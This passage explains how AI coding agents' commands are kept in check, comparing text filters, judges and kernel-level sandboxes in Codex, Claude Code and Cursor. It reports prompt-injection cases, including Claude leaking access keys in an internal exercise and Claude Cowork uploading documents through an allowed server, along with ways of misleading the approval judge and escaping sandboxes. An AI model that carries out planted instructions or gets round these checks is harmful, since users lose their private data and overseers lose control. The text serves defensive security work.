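Mistral repaired its filter. Microsoft planned to parse commands with the tree-sitter parser starting in version 1.106 of Visual Studio Code. Tyriar cautioned in the same request that the editor might still miss commands inside other commands.

After dropping the denylist, Cursor made Auto-review its recommended setting in May 2026. Commands on the user's allowlist run at once, other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and the judge reviews the rest. So a command the user never thought of starts in the sandbox or goes to the judge, whereas a denylist would have let it through. In October, Cursor added an option to require approval before the agent reads files outside the project.

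OpenAI put its judge at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the judge, which approved 713.
- Of the seven it refused, the agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

Without the judge, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. In this example, only 7% of actions require an individual decision about whether they are acceptable, and the sandbox limits what the other 93% can do. The ratio depends on the task and how tightly the user configures the sandbox.

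Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not "a guarantee of security". Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also don't consider it a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

All of these companies still use command rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let its own engineers' agents run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, and other rules that block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Rules suit this job because they are fast and engineers can predict which commands will run without delay.

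### How far the public record goes

A published flaw shows that a filter can fail, but not how often it fails in use. Adversa's 10 out of 11 is a count of products, and an agent is among the ten even if its filter stopped most of the variants in the test. The count also doesn't measure how often anyone tries such variants on real users. Both October flaws have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which measures how much harm an attacker could do, not how many users have been harmed.

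Many of these reports come from companies that sell security products. The article about Cursor's denylist, for instance, recommends an extension made by Backslash, the company that found the flaws. This is a reason to be careful with the alarming language, but not to dismiss the finding. Cursor acknowledged the problems and retired the feature, and a maker's fix is usually stronger evidence than the finder's description of the danger.

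The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or reported, and it can lag behind repairs, as when Mistral fixed its filter a month before the advisory appeared. Outsiders can inspect open-source agents more easily than closed ones, so open-source products can have more known flaws without having worse filters.

Anthropic has published an analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, with a model grading the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions from accounts that share their data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The analysis compares two kinds of reviewer and doesn't isolate what the pattern rules contributed.

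Another favourable result is even weaker evidence of how well the filter works. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of these attacks.

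## Enforcing limits when the command runs

To open a file or reach another computer, a running program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can deny the request. By then the shell has expanded the command and Make has read the makefile, so nobody has to predict what they will do.

`cat notes.txt`, `head notes.txt` and a Python script that prints the file all open `notes.txt` for reading through the kernel. One rule against reading that file stops all of them without listing any commands.

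### `make test` inside a sandbox

Suppose a sandbox lets commands read most files but write only in the project folder, and blocks network access. The makefile's recipe for `test` has three lines. The first runs Python tests and saves the results in `report.txt`, the second copies that report to the user's home folder, and the third downloads new sample data.

| Step | Request to the kernel | Result |
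|---|---|---|
| The agent's software starts a shell with the limits in place | Run the shell | Allowed |
| The shell finds Make | Run `/usr/bin/make` | Allowed, under the same limits |
| Make looks up the recipe | Open the makefile for reading | Allowed |
| Make starts a shell for the first line, which starts Python | Run `/bin/sh`, then `python3` | Allowed, under the same limits |
| The tests save their results | Create `report.txt` in the project | Allowed |
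| The second line copies the report | Create a file in the home folder | Refused |

Make normally stops when a line fails, so it never reaches the download. Even without the second line, the download would fail because the sandbox has no network access.

According to GNU, Make runs recipes with `/bin/sh` unless the makefile names another shell. A filter that parsed the recipe would need to know which shell's grammar applied. The sandbox works the same with any shell, because each program inherits the limits of the program that started it. If the recipe changes, the kernel decides whether to allow whatever the new one requests.

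The run in the table ended halfway, leaving a report in the project but no copy in the home folder. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a Linux sandbox that can keep a command's file changes separate from the real files until the command finishes. The user can then preview the changes and keep or discard them. This addresses the problem of partly completed work that Hamlen and colleagues raised about monitors, but only for files, since Sandlock cannot take back a message already sent over the network. Wang and Zheng ran Make, Python and the testing tool pytest unmodified in Sandlock after granting access to the temporary folders the tools need.

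### Ways to set the limits

Operating systems already record which users may read or write each file. By themselves, these permissions do little to restrict a coding agent, because its commands normally run under the user's account and can do whatever the user can.

Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent, so OpenAI had to build its own. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, describes two attempts, the first of which gave sandboxed commands an extra identity. A command could change a file only if both the user and this identity had permission, and the identity had permission only in the project folder and any other folders the user had listed.

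That worked for files but not for the network. The first version changed the settings that tell programs how to connect, so that ordinary tools would fail, but a program could ignore those settings. Wiesen calls this block "advisory". A firewall rule that named a program was too coarse, because it couldn't block one sandboxed run of Python without blocking Python everywhere. OpenAI therefore created two new Windows accounts for sandboxed commands and had the firewall block all outgoing traffic from one of them. The drawback is that someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup. InfoQ (2026) summarised this design in June.

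Seccomp, one of several narrower mechanisms in Linux, restricts the system calls that a program can make. Its filters can check the numbers passed in a call but cannot read text stored elsewhere in memory, such as file names. A filter can therefore block a type of system call, but cannot block it only for certain file names. Because seccomp filters never check this text, a program cannot get past them by changing it between the check and its use. A command filter that reads a makefile before Make does is open to this kind of change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

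Landlock, another Linux feature, can restrict access to particular files and folders. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that any program can use it to restrict itself, even without administrator rights. The restrictions then apply to every program it starts, and those programs can add restrictions but not remove them. Landlock's network rules use port numbers, so a rule can allow connections on port 443, which most websites use, but cannot allow some websites and block others.

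A sandbox that allows some websites and blocks others needs a component that checks their names. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic and checks the name of each destination against a list. A program that ignores the proxy cannot connect, whereas in the first Windows version of OpenAI's sandbox, such a program got an unrestricted connection.

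A container gives programs their own view of the files, the network and other running programs, but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel too. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues for containers because an agent in a narrower sandbox keeps needing access to the rest of the computer for basic jobs such as installing software. Docker sells container software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but several common development tools, including Docker's own, do fail to work in Claude Code's sandbox.

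Stronger isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine and can reach only the folders it is given. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Business customers also found that their security software couldn't monitor what happened in the virtual machine.

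### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The table shows the default limits on shell commands in Codex and Claude Code, according to OpenAI's 2026 documentation and Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Writing | Project and temporary folders | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
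| Reading | Almost everywhere | Almost everywhere |
| Network | Off | Through the proxy, with an initially empty list of allowed sites |
| If the sandbox can't work | Refuses a command whose limits it can't enforce | Runs commands unsandboxed unless the user changes a setting |

Both products protect some files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings, because a command that edited them might give later commands more access.

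Neither default protects private files. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read password files unless the user lists them as blocked, and Claude Code has no built-in list. A user can also have the sandbox give commands a placeholder instead of a password or access key. The proxy then inserts the real value into requests to approved sites, so the command can log in without receiving the real value.

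Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send private files away, and without file limits it could change the computer to gain network access.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why such limits matter even with a capable model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending private access keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. A judge that checks whether the user asked for an action had no basis for blocking this one, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

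Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file and web tools, which are still subject to permission rules. To put everything inside one boundary, a user has to run the whole program in a container or similar environment.

Claude Code also uses text patterns to let some commands run outside its sandbox. Users can list these commands, such as those for the container program Docker. Claude Code matches the list against the command's text, so it misses `make test` even if the makefile calls `docker`. This mistake is safe because the command stays in the sandbox and at worst fails.

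Commands can also leave the sandbox through retries, which are riskier. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can run it again outside, normally after the user or the judge approves. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no further approval. A user who allowed `make *` to avoid a few prompts has also allowed `make test` to rerun without the sandbox's limits if it fails inside. Users can turn these retries off.

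### What sandboxes cost and what they save

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure convenience rather than safety, since a sandbox that permitted everything would remove every prompt. However, they suggest that most of what a coding agent does can run under fairly tight restrictions.

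Enforcing limits when the command runs can add little delay. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Starting the same command in a new Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. An agent that runs thirty commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of each minute starting new containers. Many setups avoid this by keeping one container open for the whole session.

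Sandlock barely slowed programs that were already running. The Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while in Docker it ran at about 76% of its normal rate. Checking individual network destinations slowed programs more, raising the time for a short exchange of messages from 20 to 55 microseconds, but a call to a language model takes thousands of times longer.

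Wang and Zheng measured their own system, Sandlock, on a single computer and tested its enforcement with only ten checks, all of which it passed. They still recommend virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers, because Sandlock relies on the computer's kernel being sound.

### Replacing the shell with fixed tools

Shell commands are hard to judge largely because the shell can express so much. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the agent a set of fixed tools instead of a shell. For example, one tool might take a word and a file in the project, and count the lines that contain the word. The tool's code checks both inputs and then starts `grep` directly with a list of arguments. No shell processes the list, so `$WORD` and any nested command remain literal text.

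The program that receives the arguments can still misread them. Someone who wants to count the lines containing `-v` might run `grep -c -v notes.txt`, but `grep` would treat `-v` as an option and `notes.txt` as the search text. The separator `--` prevents this by marking the end of the options, so in `grep -c -- -v notes.txt`, `-v` can only be the search text. The security company Trail of Bits recommends such separators for any tool that passes an agent's text to a program (*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*).

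Typed arguments narrow the choice further by specifying which values each argument can take, such as a whole number from 1 to 100 or the name of an existing file in the project. Code can check these conditions exactly and quickly. Rice's theorem does not apply to these checks because the arguments are not programs.

This advantage disappears once a tool runs code that the agent can change. For example, a `run_tests` tool that takes no arguments still runs `make test`, so an agent that can edit the makefile can use it to run any program. Coding agents need to both edit files and run tests, so fixed tools suit narrower jobs better, such as searching a company's documents. For a coding agent, fixed tools reduce the number of risky commands, but `run_tests` still needs a sandbox.

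A less drastic option is to keep the shell but accept only commands that the filter can fully analyze. Codex has a setting that automatically runs only read commands known to be safe and leaves the user to decide on the others. Li's filter went further and accepted only part of Bash, which left some tasks unfinished.

### Why a program's name permits too much

`sort notes.txt` prints a file's lines in alphabetical order and changes nothing, but `sort -o sorted.txt notes.txt` saves them in `sorted.txt` and replaces whatever that file contained. Someone who puts `sort` on an allowlist thinking it only prints text has allowed both commands. A fixed tool that sorts a file and prints the result gives the agent no argument for naming an output file.

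Many ordinary programs have dozens of options, and some options write files or start other programs. Trail of Bits found that the options of pre-approved programs could let unapproved code run in three popular agents. Blocking all options would make the programs useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing what every option does. Among defenses, the company ranks sandboxes first, fixed tools second and lists of approved program names last. Cursor also chose a sandbox, which its *Agent Sandboxing* presents as an alternative to "extremely granular allowlist functionality".

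When an adversary controls a program, its name is also weak evidence of what it can do, because the same abilities can exist under another name. Wang and Zheng let a developer's code examine the name and arguments of each program as it starts, but they warn that this is "not a containment boundary" and use it as a signal. For example, installing a project's software usually requires the network but testing it often doesn't, so the sandbox can cut off network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts.

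Allowlists of website names have the same weakness. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network allowlist includes them. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents through those servers to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company now recognizes that allowing a site permits everything the site can do. Its proxy now passes requests to Anthropic's servers only when they carry the session's own credentials, which is closer to permitting an action than permitting a name.

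### Harm inside the permitted area

A sandbox that lets an agent write in the project folder also lets it delete every file there. The kernel receives the same kind of request whether the agent is clearing out old test results or erasing a week of unsaved work, and nothing in the request shows which the user wanted. Zed, whose editor now runs its agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, says it has not solved the problem of judging what a user would want. Narrower permissions help a little. For example, Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

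Harm can also occur later, outside the sandbox. For example, Codex may edit a build script inside the sandbox, and the user may run that script the next day in an ordinary terminal, where the sandbox's limits don't apply. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat changes to such files as sensitive. It also notes that a website's presence on the permitted list doesn't mean it is trustworthy.

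Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports such flaws in several leading products.

### The case for keeping command filters

Unlike a sandbox, a filter acts before a command starts. It can also stop common accidents that a sandbox permits, such as deleting the whole project folder, because it can recognize them from the command's text. Claude Code keeps its deny rules and its check for deletions of critical folders active even when sandboxed commands otherwise run without prompts.

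Matching a command's text can also distinguish actions that a network rule cannot. `git fetch` downloads other people's changes to a project and `git push` publishes the user's own, but both connect to the same site, so a proxy that checks only the site's name must allow both or neither. A rule that requires approval for any command beginning with `git push` catches the usual way to publish. Anthropic gives this rule as an example of one that still triggers a prompt when the command runs inside the sandbox.

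Such checks take almost no time. Even CARE, run without its judge, takes far less time per command than a sandbox takes to start.

A filter can also give a clear reason for a refusal, because whoever writes a rule can state its purpose. For example, the filter can tell an agent that it needs permission to publish code, and the agent can then ask for it. Sandbox refusals can be hard to interpret. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a database program, the error may read "Network is unreachable" or report that the computer couldn't look up the site's name. An agent could easily mistake this for a broken connection and spend several commands trying to fix it.

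The filter is also a convenient place to log commands, since every command passes through it in readable form along with the verdict. Trail of Bits recommends logging every command an agent runs. The log matters more when the command runs in a virtual machine that the company's security software cannot inspect. Like the filter, the log captures only the command's text, so an entry for `make test` doesn't record what the makefile contained when it ran.

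The main objection is that people may rely on the filter as if it were the security boundary. Trail of Bits calls a list of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed", and measurements of real denylists support that view when an attacker chooses the commands. If there is a sandbox, a command the filter misses can still do harm, but only within the sandbox's limits. The filter's author can then drop the rules meant to catch every way of reading a file and keep the few that cover likely accidents or actions such as publishing code. A shorter list also interrupts people less often, so they have less reason to turn the filter off.
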